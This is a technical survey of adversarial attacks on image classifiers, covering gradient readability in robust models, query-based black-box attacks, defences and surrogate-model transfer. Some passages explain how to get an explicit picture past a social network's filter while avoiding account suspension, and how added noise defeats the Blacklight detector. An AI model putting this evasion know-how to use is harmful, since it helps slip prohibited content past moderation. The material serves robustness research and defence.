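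An attack doesn't need most of the mask's fine detail. In another test, a randomly chosen 20% of the pixel values got the correct sign and a coin toss set each of the others. One step with a budget of 0.05 still fooled the network on more than 60% of pictures. About half of the coin tosses were right, so about 60% of all the signs were correct, and the expected first-order rise in the loss was a fifth of what the full sign mask gives. Two masks can therefore differ in a large share of their pixels and both fool the network, so it makes little sense to look for meaning in individual specks.

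### Why robust models have readable gradients

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from linear models. They define the alignment between a picture x and its saliency map g as

|x·g| / ‖g‖₂

which is large when the map resembles the picture or its negative. For a linear classifier without a bias, g is the weight vector and x·g is the score, so the alignment is exactly the distance from the picture to the decision boundary. A more robust linear model must have a map that looks more like the picture.

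A bias breaks the equality between alignment and distance to the boundary. In the four-pixel model, x·w is 1.1 and the length of w is 4.24, so the alignment is 0.26. The bias of −0.6 lowers the score to 0.5, so the distance to the boundary is only 0.12. Deep ReLU networks have many biases, and their gradient changes from place to place, so the two are even less closely related.

Etmann and colleagues tested it by training networks with increasingly strong penalties on large gradients. As the networks became more robust, their median alignment rose steadily on ImageNet, and rose and then levelled off on MNIST. But within a single ImageNet network, pictures with higher alignment were no harder to attack than the others, so a clear saliency map for one photograph is no evidence that the model is robust on it.

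Alignment explains why the map resembles the picture, but not why the static disappears. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) addresses this with the idea that realistic pictures lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to a picture can either move along the surface to another realistic picture or leave the surface. The paper proves that, for very small random noise, the share of a model's sensitivity that comes from leaving the surface equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off it. If little of a model's sensitivity comes from leaving the surface, its gradient must therefore consist mostly of realistic changes.

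The earlier two-input example shows how large the difference can be. Its training examples lie along the direction (1, 0.01). If the score equals the first input, the gradient is (1, 0), and 0.01% of its squared length is off that line. If the score equals 100 times the second input, the gradient is (0, 100), and 99.99% of its squared length is off the line. Both gradients have nearly the same component along the line, which is the part that classifies the data.

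Robust training tends to remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface, because a classifier can tell the classes apart without it. A penalty on the whole gradient pushes down both parts, but the classifier still needs the part along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't prove it. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support it for three training methods: penalising large gradients, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. As they strengthened each method, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same.

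With still stronger training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients were most readable at an intermediate strength, so very robust but inaccurate models can have unreadable gradients. These measurements are indirect, because Srinivas and colleagues had to estimate the surface with one neural network and judge readability by comparing the gradients with the output of another, a diffusion model.

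Two earlier theorems also suggest this. Ilyas and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper on non-robust features that, for two classes drawn from normal distributions, robust training turns a linear classifier's gradient towards the line joining the class averages. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) shows that, to first order and under some assumptions, one form of robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus 2ε times the distance between the input gradient of the model's probability for the correct class and that of the true probability.

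Robust models' maps are also sparse, with a few bright areas on an almost blank background. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the dual norm, which is L1 for masks limited in L-infinity. Training against such masks acts roughly like a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, which favours concentrating the gradient in a few pixels. Suppose a linear model has to give a score of 1 to a picture with pixel values 1 and 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both do this. The first pair has an L1 norm of 1 and the second 1.2, so an L1 penalty selects (1, 0), which uses only one pixel. An L2 penalty selects (0.8, 0.4), which has the smaller L2 norm.

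Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The proof covers a limit in which the data and the width grow without bound while the budget shrinks to zero, so it only suggests what happens in deep networks at normal budgets. But the measurements agree with it. Adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm in their experiments, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that robust classifiers' gradient entries are much more concentrated around zero. So the clean look of these maps may depend partly on which norm the developers trained against.

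### Training for readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients readable, the reverse may also be true. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) improved robustness by using saliency maps during training to imitate adversarial noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the idea without any perturbed pictures. They added a term to the training loss that pushes the gradient of each class's logit towards a chosen, meaningful direction. In the simplest version, this direction runs from the current picture towards one fixed training picture of that class. In the most elaborate, a diffusion model supplies the direction.

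They then ran AutoAttack on the networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

| Training | Clean pictures | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

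Shaping the gradient clearly made these networks more robust, though adversarial training against the matching norm did better. The result was less consistent for a vision transformer. Gradients from the diffusion model gave 22.1% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, while gradients towards one picture per class gave 0.2%.

The conclusion is weaker because the training term requires much more than a readable gradient. If a logit's gradient pointed at the same fixed picture from everywhere, the logit could depend only on the distance to that picture. The network would then classify by comparing distances to ten stored pictures, and small masks change these distances only slightly. The networks met this condition only approximately, but their robustness still seems to come from the simple function the term encourages. Another model could have readable gradients at the test pictures without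 having such a function. Ganz and colleagues also judged readability by eye, because they had no accepted way to measure it.

### Bright pixels that do not matter

Saliency maps are useful as explanations only if the pixels with the largest gradient entries are the ones that matter. Shah and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradient entries.
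2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels and another that keeps only the same number of bottom-ranked ones, setting the rest to zero.
3. Train a new network on each dataset and compare their accuracies.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the top-ranked ones whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of each picture. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy. Ordinary networks without convolutions passed the test on photographs of house numbers, but their rankings were no better than random on small pictures of clothing.

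This test measures how much information the pixels hold for a new network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each picture mattered. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

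When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only that block. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients "leak" features from other pictures, highlighting the bottom block because other pictures have a digit there. They prove that this can happen in a simplified version of the task. The gradient is still a correct derivative. A network that has to recognise digits in either block can respond to small changes in both, so the same map can guide an attack well even when it explains the prediction poorly.

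### What a tester can conclude

The amount of structure in a gradient is related to a model's robustness. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns this structure into a score for ranking models. The method keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, in some settings dropping the smallest entries, then finds the edges in the resulting picture and measures how well they match the edges in the original photograph. With ten unlabelled photographs and one gradient for each, the score ranked pairs of models in the same order as a strong attack 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 38 models included image classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures; for the latter, the figure was 73.1%. Shuffling the gradient's entries made the rankings much worse, so the arrangement of the entries matters as well as their values.

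The score still put about one pair in six in the wrong order, and Wang and colleagues recommend it only as a first stage before attacks or formal proofs. It is also relative, so it can suggest that one model is more robust than another, but not how many pictures either would classify correctly at a budget of 8/255.

A readable mask is weaker evidence of robustness when it comes from a new defence. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence had readable masks and still fell to better attacks, although Tsipras and colleagues had argued that a model's robustness is less likely to come from gradient masking if attacks change the image in meaningful ways. Static is also inconclusive. Undefended networks normally produce it, though their gradients may work well in an attack, and networks regularised so heavily that they have lost accuracy can produce it too. A completely uniform picture is more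 informative, because it may mean the gradient has rounded to zero. The tester can check this by looking at the raw numbers before any rescaling.

To find out whether a model relies on a bright region, the tester should change that region and rerun the model. Shah and colleagues blanked out the patterned block, which took one forward pass per picture and showed them what the saliency map had not. Blanking a region can make a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the check is worth repeating with other fillings, such as a blurred copy or a patch from another picture.

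## Estimating the gradient from a model's answers

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot run backpropagation, but can still change an input, send it to the model and see how the answer changes. Each input sent in this way is a query. What the attacker can work out depends on what the model returns:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The exact input gradient | One forward and one backward pass |
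| Every class score | The loss at any picture, and so an estimate of the gradient | Two queries for the slope in each direction tested |
| The top class and its score | The same estimate, but only for the class on top | Extra queries to keep the right class on top |
| The top label only | Which side of a decision boundary a picture is on, and so the boundary's position and slope | About ten queries to find the boundary to within a thousandth of a line |
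| No queries | Nothing about this model, only the gradient of a different one | No queries |

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues studied attacks on models that return only the top scores or only labels, because commercial services work this way. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for a few leading classes, and photo apps attached labels without scores.

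It hardly matters in an untargeted attack if the attacker sees only the top score, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, which remains the highest until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the target class usually starts with a much lower score, which the attacker can't see.

### One pixel at a time

The simplest estimate is a finite difference. The attacker changes one input value slightly and divides the change in the loss by the size of the step. In the four-pixel model, raising the third pixel by 0.01 changes the loss by −0.01122. Dividing by 0.01 gives −1.122, while the exact gradient entry is −1.133. The estimate is off because the loss is curved, and querying the model on both sides of the pixel's original value of 0.30 removes most of the error. Subtracting the loss at 0.29 from the loss at 0.31 and dividing by 0.02 gives −1.133.

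Smaller steps reduce the curvature error but increase the rounding error. Suppose a service reports probabilities to two decimal places. Raising pixel 3 by 0.01 moves the reported probability from 0.62 to 0.63, which gives an estimate of −1.60. Raising pixel 2 by 0.01 leaves the reported probability at 0.62, so the estimate for that pixel is zero.

The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated this number for Inception-v3, an image classifier that takes 268,203 input values. At two queries per value, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. If each query took 20 milliseconds, that would take about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

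ZOO (zeroth order optimization) estimates the slopes for a small batch of values instead of the full gradient, updates those values and moves on to another batch. It also searches over fewer values and tries the more important pixels first. Its results were comparable to those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But according to Ilyas and colleagues in *Prior Convictions*, attacking an ImageNet classifier with finite differences still took hundreds of thousands of queries.

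### Many pixels at once

The 2018 attack of Ilyas and colleagues changes all the pixels together, in random directions. Its gradient estimator, called NES (natural evolution strategies), works as follows:

1. Draw a random array u with the same shape as the picture, taking each entry from a normal distribution.
2. Query the picture with a small multiple of u added, and again with the same multiple subtracted.
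3. Divide the difference between the two losses by twice that multiple. This gives the slope in the direction u.
4. Multiply u by the slope.
5. Repeat with new random arrays and average the results.

The average adds directions that raise the loss and subtracts those that lower it, so it tends to point along the gradient. PGD can then use the signs of this estimate to choose each step.

Two directions in the four-pixel model show the effect. For simplicity, let each entry of u be 1 or −1. The slope is 1.51 along (1, 1, −1, 1) and 0.755 along (−1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (0.38, 1.13, −0.38, 1.13), which matches the signs of the exact gradient except at pixel 1. With a budget of 0.1, the resulting sign mask lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, half as far as the exact mask does.

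Random directions save queries on large pictures. If a picture has d values and the gradient's entries look like draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, then to first order, a sign mask built from k random directions raises the loss by about √(k/d) times as much as the exact sign mask. For 50 directions on Inception-v3, which take 100 queries, the increase is 1.4% of the exact mask's. Using the same 100 queries on 50 individual pixel values would give about 0.02%, because the attacker would know how to change only those 50. A mask built from random directions changes every value, slightly more than half of them in the right direction.

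A rough estimate also takes far fewer queries than a full one. In the test by Ilyas and colleagues with mostly random signs, a fifth of the exact mask's first-order effect was enough to fool the classifier on more than 60% of pictures. By the square-root rule, random directions reach a fifth of that effect when k is 4% of d, which takes about 21,500 queries instead of 536,406, and many pictures need even fewer.

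### The price of each restriction

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and randomly chosen target classes. They used 1,000 pictures, or 100 for the label-only attack. The last column applies a price they quote for a commercial image filter, $2.40 per 1,000 queries:

| Access | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of the median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
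| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top score only | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the model returns only its top score, the attack starts with a picture of the target class so that the target's score is visible. It then alternates between moving the picture closer to the original image and raising the target's probability, while keeping the target as the top class. Ilyas and colleagues also used this method for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, which had thousands of classes and did not publish a list of them.

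When the model returns only labels, the attack has to construct a score. It adds random noise to the current picture many times and counts how often the target label stays on top. The label stays on top in most trials if the picture is well inside the target's region, and in fewer if it is near the edge. NES can follow the slope of this count, but each count takes many queries, so the total reached millions.

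### Using what is already known about gradients

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Each measured slope gives one linear equation in the gradient's entries. When there are far fewer equations than entries, least squares gives the shortest gradient that satisfies every equation, and no other estimate that fits the measurements has a smaller error. NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, so an attacker needs information from outside the queries to do much better.

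Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, and so are a gradient's entries for neighbouring pixels. The bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues uses the first similarity by keeping a running estimate of the gradient and correcting it with a few queries at each step. It can also use the second by estimating a single number for each square tile of pixels. Tiles 10 pixels wide would reduce the number of unknowns for Inception-v3 from 268,203 to about 2,700.

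They tested untargeted attacks on ImageNet pictures with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Failures, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Average queries when successful, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 34.4% | 1,735 |
| Bandit attack with the previous gradient | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1,781 |
| Bandit attack with the previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 15.5% | 1,117 |

The query averages understate the improvement, because the better attacks also succeed on harder pictures. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the full bandit attack needed an average of 703 queries, compared with 1,735 for NES.

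### Random search

An attacker can also use random search, which doesn't require estimating the gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the picture, keeps it if the loss rises and discards it otherwise. Square Attack, the best-known example, changes a randomly placed square of pixels each time.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested Square Attack on an undefended ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. It fooled the classifier on 99.5% of pictures, using 134 queries on average when it succeeded. The bandit attack fooled the classifier on 87.1%, with an average of 252 queries. An attack can therefore succeed without a good estimate of the gradient, provided that it proposes the kinds of changes networks are sensitive to.

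*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks from 2017 onwards. Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks that use the model's scores. Whether the attacker saw scores or only labels, the strongest attacks combined queries with a surrogate model, to which the attacker has full access. For some pictures, every attack failed, largely because the pictures were far from the model's decision boundary.

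General-purpose search methods also work when the perturbation budget is large. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried several, including evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of masks and build new ones from the best. On CIFAR-10, the budget mattered most. With L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, most methods changed the label of most pictures, but at 0.01 they almost always failed, although each run could test up to 250,000 masks. That failure is weak evidence of robustness, because Szegedy and colleagues used gradients in 2013 to find masks with an average distortion of only 0.0065, though on other networks.

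### Following the boundary with labels alone

When a model returns only a label, most small changes to a picture leave the answer the same and so provide little information. At a decision boundary, however, a small random change has about an even chance of flipping the label. Many label-only attacks therefore work there:

1. Start from any picture that the model labels differently from the original, such as another photograph.
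2. Use binary search along the line back to the original to find the boundary.
3. Query small random changes around that point. Add up the changes that give a wrong label and subtract the ones that give the correct label.
4. Use the result as an estimate of the direction in which the margin rises, and use that direction to find a boundary point closer to the original. Then repeat.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) expresses the third step as an average of random directions, each multiplied by 1 or −1. This is the NES formula with each slope replaced by its sign. If the boundary is nearly flat and there are far fewer directions than pixels, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is still about 80% of what exact slopes along the same directions would give.

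Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, moved randomly along the boundary instead of estimating the gradient's direction. It needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find minimal masks on ImageNet. Salmani and colleagues report that later methods, including HopSkipJump (HSJA), which does estimate the direction, reduced the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

For L-infinity budgets, RayS simplifies the search by considering only masks that change every pixel by the same amount. It looks for the sign of each pixel's change and the smallest size that flips the label. In the four-pixel model, suppose the search starts by darkening pixels 1, 3 and 4 and brightening pixel 2. The label flips once the change reaches 0.125 per pixel. Reversing the sign for pixel 4 lowers this to 0.0625, so the search keeps that reversal. Reversing any other sign makes the result worse. The final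 pattern matches the sign mask that the gradient would give, although the attacker has seen only labels. On real pictures, RayS reverses large blocks of pixels first and then smaller ones.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of search approaches the gradient's signs if each round picks nearly the most influential block. The paper's attack, DPAttack, improves the starting pattern by using the signs of noise that has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the picture. Generating this noise takes no queries. On ResNet-50, such patterns reached the boundary at an average size of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for ordinary random noise.

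They tested untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet pictures for each query limit, with a budget of 0.05. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two candidate patterns directly instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary:

| Queries allowed | HSJA | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
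| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A large CLIP model was harder to fool. DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries and needed tens of thousands to get close to 100%. Against four commercial image-labelling services, its success rates ranged from 75% to 100%, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. But an untargeted attack on such a service succeeds as soon as the top label changes, which may be easy when several labels suit the same picture.

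Targeted attacks remain harder because few sign patterns lead to a particular class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how few by taking the signs of the difference between a reference picture and the original, then checking whether a mask of any size with that sign pattern produced the target label. On ImageNet, 10.1% of the patterns worked when the reference came from the target class, and 0.5% when it came from another class.

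If each target-class reference independently had a 10.1% chance of producing a working pattern, 22 references would produce at least one about 90% of the time. Similar references tend to fail together, so GuidedRay generates varied ones and tests each with one query. It then uses RayS's search to refine the first one that works. GuidedRay succeeded more often than five other label-only attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000. The attacker needs at least one picture that the model already assigns to the target class.

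### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries can be misleading if some of them carry a penalty. Suppose someone wants to get an explicit picture past a social network's filter. Salmani and colleagues note that in an ordinary label-only attack, the filter recognises about half of the queries as explicit. If the network suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses the account after about 20 posts.

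Earlier "stealthy" attacks reduced the number of flagged queries but didn't account for the number of unflagged ones. One made about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account is limited to ten violations and 2,400 posts, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400.

Salmani and colleagues minimise the total cost instead. Binary search tests the middle of the remaining interval, so about half of its queries get flagged. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, their search tests a point a tenth of the way in from the unflagged end. About one query in ten then gets flagged, which lowers the average cost per query from 5 units to 1.8. Each answer narrows the interval less, but finding the boundary still costs about 23% less. They also move the random samples for the gradient estimate towards the unflagged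 side and give the flagged answers more weight. These changes improved on existing attacks by up to 40% in some settings.

### Adding noise to the answers

A service can make its answers less useful to an attacker by adding random noise to every query before classifying it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection depends on how large the noise is relative to the attacker's test steps. When both were 0.01, the NES attack almost always succeeded.

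The attacker can respond with larger steps, but these give a cruder estimate. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. The attacker can also average repeated queries. If the loss is nearly linear and the defender's noise is twice the size of the attacker's step, the attacker has to repeat each comparison about eight times to reduce the noise to the level of the signal. Larger noise would offer more protection, but it makes the model less accurate for everyone else. Qin and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy by fine-tuning the model on noisy pictures.

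### Returning misleading scores

Other defences change the scores but keep the top label. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, makes an attacker's helpful changes look harmful. In its simplest version, with intervals of length 1, it reports a true lead of 2.9 for the correct class as 2.1 and a true lead of 2.1 as 2.9. An attacker who reduces the true lead from 2.9 to 2.1 therefore sees the reported lead rise and discards the change. However, an attacker who knows about the defence can do the reverse and keep changes that raise the reported lead.

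A later version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) cut the defended model's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with an attack that switches between lowering and raising the reported lead whenever it stops making progress. Their own defence breaks the reported scores into many short, disconnected pieces, so the attacker can't tell whether a lower number means progress.

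Javeri and colleagues use the model's true input gradient to design the misleading scores. Their Gradient Confusion Defense chooses probabilities whose slopes point the attacker away from that gradient. They compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The sign attack in the table estimates only the signs of the gradient:

| Defence | Square Attack succeeds | Sign attack succeeds | Bandit attack succeeds |
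|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per prediction. It also makes the reported confidence less reliable for ordinary users. On ImageNet, it moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes.

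The adaptive tests of this defence were weak. One attack averaged ten answers to each query, but the defence isn't random, so the ten answers are identical and repeating the query only uses up the query limit faster. On an ImageNet transformer, this attack succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and the alternating attack on 30.1%, both below the 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack. An attack designed against gradient confusion might do considerably better.

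Score-altering defences have a more basic limit, which is that an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels. Fu and colleagues point out that a defence that never changes the label has no effect on a label-only attack. When Javeri and colleagues tested defences on ResNet-50, the best one reduced Square Attack's success rate to 47.1% within 1,000 queries. DPAttack, a label-only attack, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of pictures under the same limits on noise and queries, and altered scores would not have affected it. The two experiments used different samples of pictures, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

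### Detecting an attack from its queries

Attacks send many similar pictures, so a service can store past queries and look for near-copies. Blacklight does this by computing short fingerprints from overlapping segments of each query and raising an alarm when too many match those of an earlier query. Another approach looks for pictures whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, since many of an attack's queries are near the boundary between classes. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity-based systems may also flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. An attacker can also spread queries over a long period, which forces the service to store and search a longer history.

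Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight with up to 100 queries per picture. It detected the earlier attacks in 95% to 100% of cases and the standard versions of DPAttack in 76.5% to 78%. When they added random noise to each query, the fingerprints no longer matched and Blacklight detected none of the attacks. With the noise, DPAttack succeeded on 41% to 43% of pictures. A detector that compares pictures less exactly might still catch these queries, at the risk of more false alarms.

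### What hidden weights do not protect against

Keeping the weights secret makes an attack take more queries but does not remove the adversarial examples. Adversarial training gives more protection. Against adversarially trained networks, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% to 50.5% of ImageNet pictures and 21% to 22.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures within 1,000 queries.

Limiting the number of queries per picture also offers little protection against an attacker who has many pictures to choose from. A version of DPAttack with a block size chosen in advance fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 20.5% of pictures within five queries each. An attacker who needs only one altered picture to get through could try up to five queries on each picture and would succeed after about five pictures on average. A detector that looks for long series of similar queries would find little.

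Query limits, noisy answers and query logs work only when the attacker sends test queries to the service. If the attacker builds the mask on another model, the service receives only the finished picture, so it has no earlier queries to detect or to answer misleadingly.

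## Reusing a mask from another model or another image

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can compute an exact gradient on a surrogate model, build the mask there and send only the finished picture to the target. This works if the mask transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. A mask can also transfer from one picture to another, so an attacker does not always have to compute a new mask for each picture.

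### The angle between the two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a condition for success from the first-order approximation of the loss. Under an L2 limit of ε, the effect on the target of a mask made along the surrogate's gradient is

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × length of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

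The target's own gradient would give a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the four-pixel model is the hidden target. Its weights are (2, −1, 3, −2) and its score is 0.5. With an L2 budget of 0.2, a mask along its own gradient lowers the score by 0.849. A surrogate's mask therefore flips the label if the cosine is above 0.5/0.849, or 0.59, which means an angle of less than 54 degrees. One of these two surrogates is close enough:

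| Surrogate's weights | Cosine | Fall in the target's score | Target's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 2, −1) | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.17, label flips |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.15, label stays |

Under an L-infinity limit, a mask transfers well only if the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's on the pixels that matter most to the target. The first surrogate has the wrong sign only for pixel 2, the least important one, so its sign mask with a budget of 0.1 lowers the target's score by 0.6. The second surrogate also has the wrong sign for pixel 4, and its mask lowers the score by only 0.2.

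*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a direct test of the angle condition. The researchers trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

In the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient and the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a different sample of the same data changes its loss a lot, the attack may climb a peak in the loss that no other model has. Simpler, more strongly regularised models therefore tend to make better surrogates, even for complex targets. Masks that push well past the surrogate's boundary also transfer better than the smallest masks that fool it.

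### Early evidence

Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that different networks often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues then measured this transfer between an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images altered with the ordinary network's masks, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those altered with the adversarially trained network's masks. The angle between the two networks' gradients is the same whichever network makes the mask, so the difference probably has another cause, such as the smaller gradients that adversarial training tends to produce. The 19.6% was also slightly higher than the 17.9% that FGSM achieved with the adversarially trained network's own gradient, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

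These experiments used surrogates trained on the target's own kind of data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker without a labelled dataset can get labels from the target. The attacker sends it made-up inputs, trains a surrogate on the answers, and uses the surrogate's derivatives to choose the next inputs. The surrogate gradually learns roughly where the target's decision boundaries are. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other kinds of classifier and reduced the number of queries. The method worked against services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. But Suya, Chi and colleagues wrote in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) that surrogates trained this way had worked well only for very small datasets.

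### Large networks with nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. With a typical change of about 23 grey levels, untargeted masks made on one network fooled another on 61% to 95% of pictures, even though the cosines between the networks' gradients were close to zero.

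A large mask can make up for a small cosine. Suppose a typical change of 1 grey level along the target's own gradient flips the label. With a cosine of 0.05, the surrogate's mask would have to change values by about 20 grey levels, which is within the size used here. A random direction in a picture with 150,528 values has a typical cosine of only 0.0026, so it would take almost 390. This calculation ignores curvature, which matters for changes this large, but it fits what Liu and colleagues also found, that masks with a typical change below 2 grey levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

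The networks' decision boundaries were much more alike than their gradients. The researchers plotted each network's labels for one picture on a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. All five networks gave the correct label in a similar central region, and the edge of that region was closer along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Ilyas and colleagues would expect a shared weakness like this if different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data.

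### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

An untargeted mask has to move the picture out of the region that the attacked network labels correctly, and any of the other 999 ImageNet labels will do. A targeted mask has to move it into the region for one particular label, and networks agree much less about the labels outside the correct region. On the plotted plane, no network gave more than 21 different labels, and the labels far from the original picture differed between networks.

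Liu and colleagues found that targeted masks made on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another, even when they made the masks larger. Attacking four networks at once and testing on the fifth worked much better:

| Success on a network not used to make the mask | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| Chosen label | 0–4% | 11–46% |

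The untargeted masks made on four networks were also smaller, with a typical change of about 17 grey levels instead of 23. The targeted ones were larger, at about 30.

Averaging helps because the directions that the surrogates share add up, while their individual quirks partly cancel. Suppose every pair of models, including the target, has gradients with a cosine of 0.1. If the attacker rescales the gradients of k surrogates to equal length and averages them, the result has a cosine with the target's gradient of

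0.1 × √(k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)))

This gives 0.135 for two surrogates, 0.175 for four and 0.263 for twenty. The value cannot exceed 0.316, so the first few surrogates help the most.

Targeted transfer is still unreliable when the budget is tighter and the target label is unlikely. Suya and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, and targeted the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each ImageNet picture. The best single surrogate succeeded on 0.2% of pictures, and a group of three surrogates succeeded on 3.4%.

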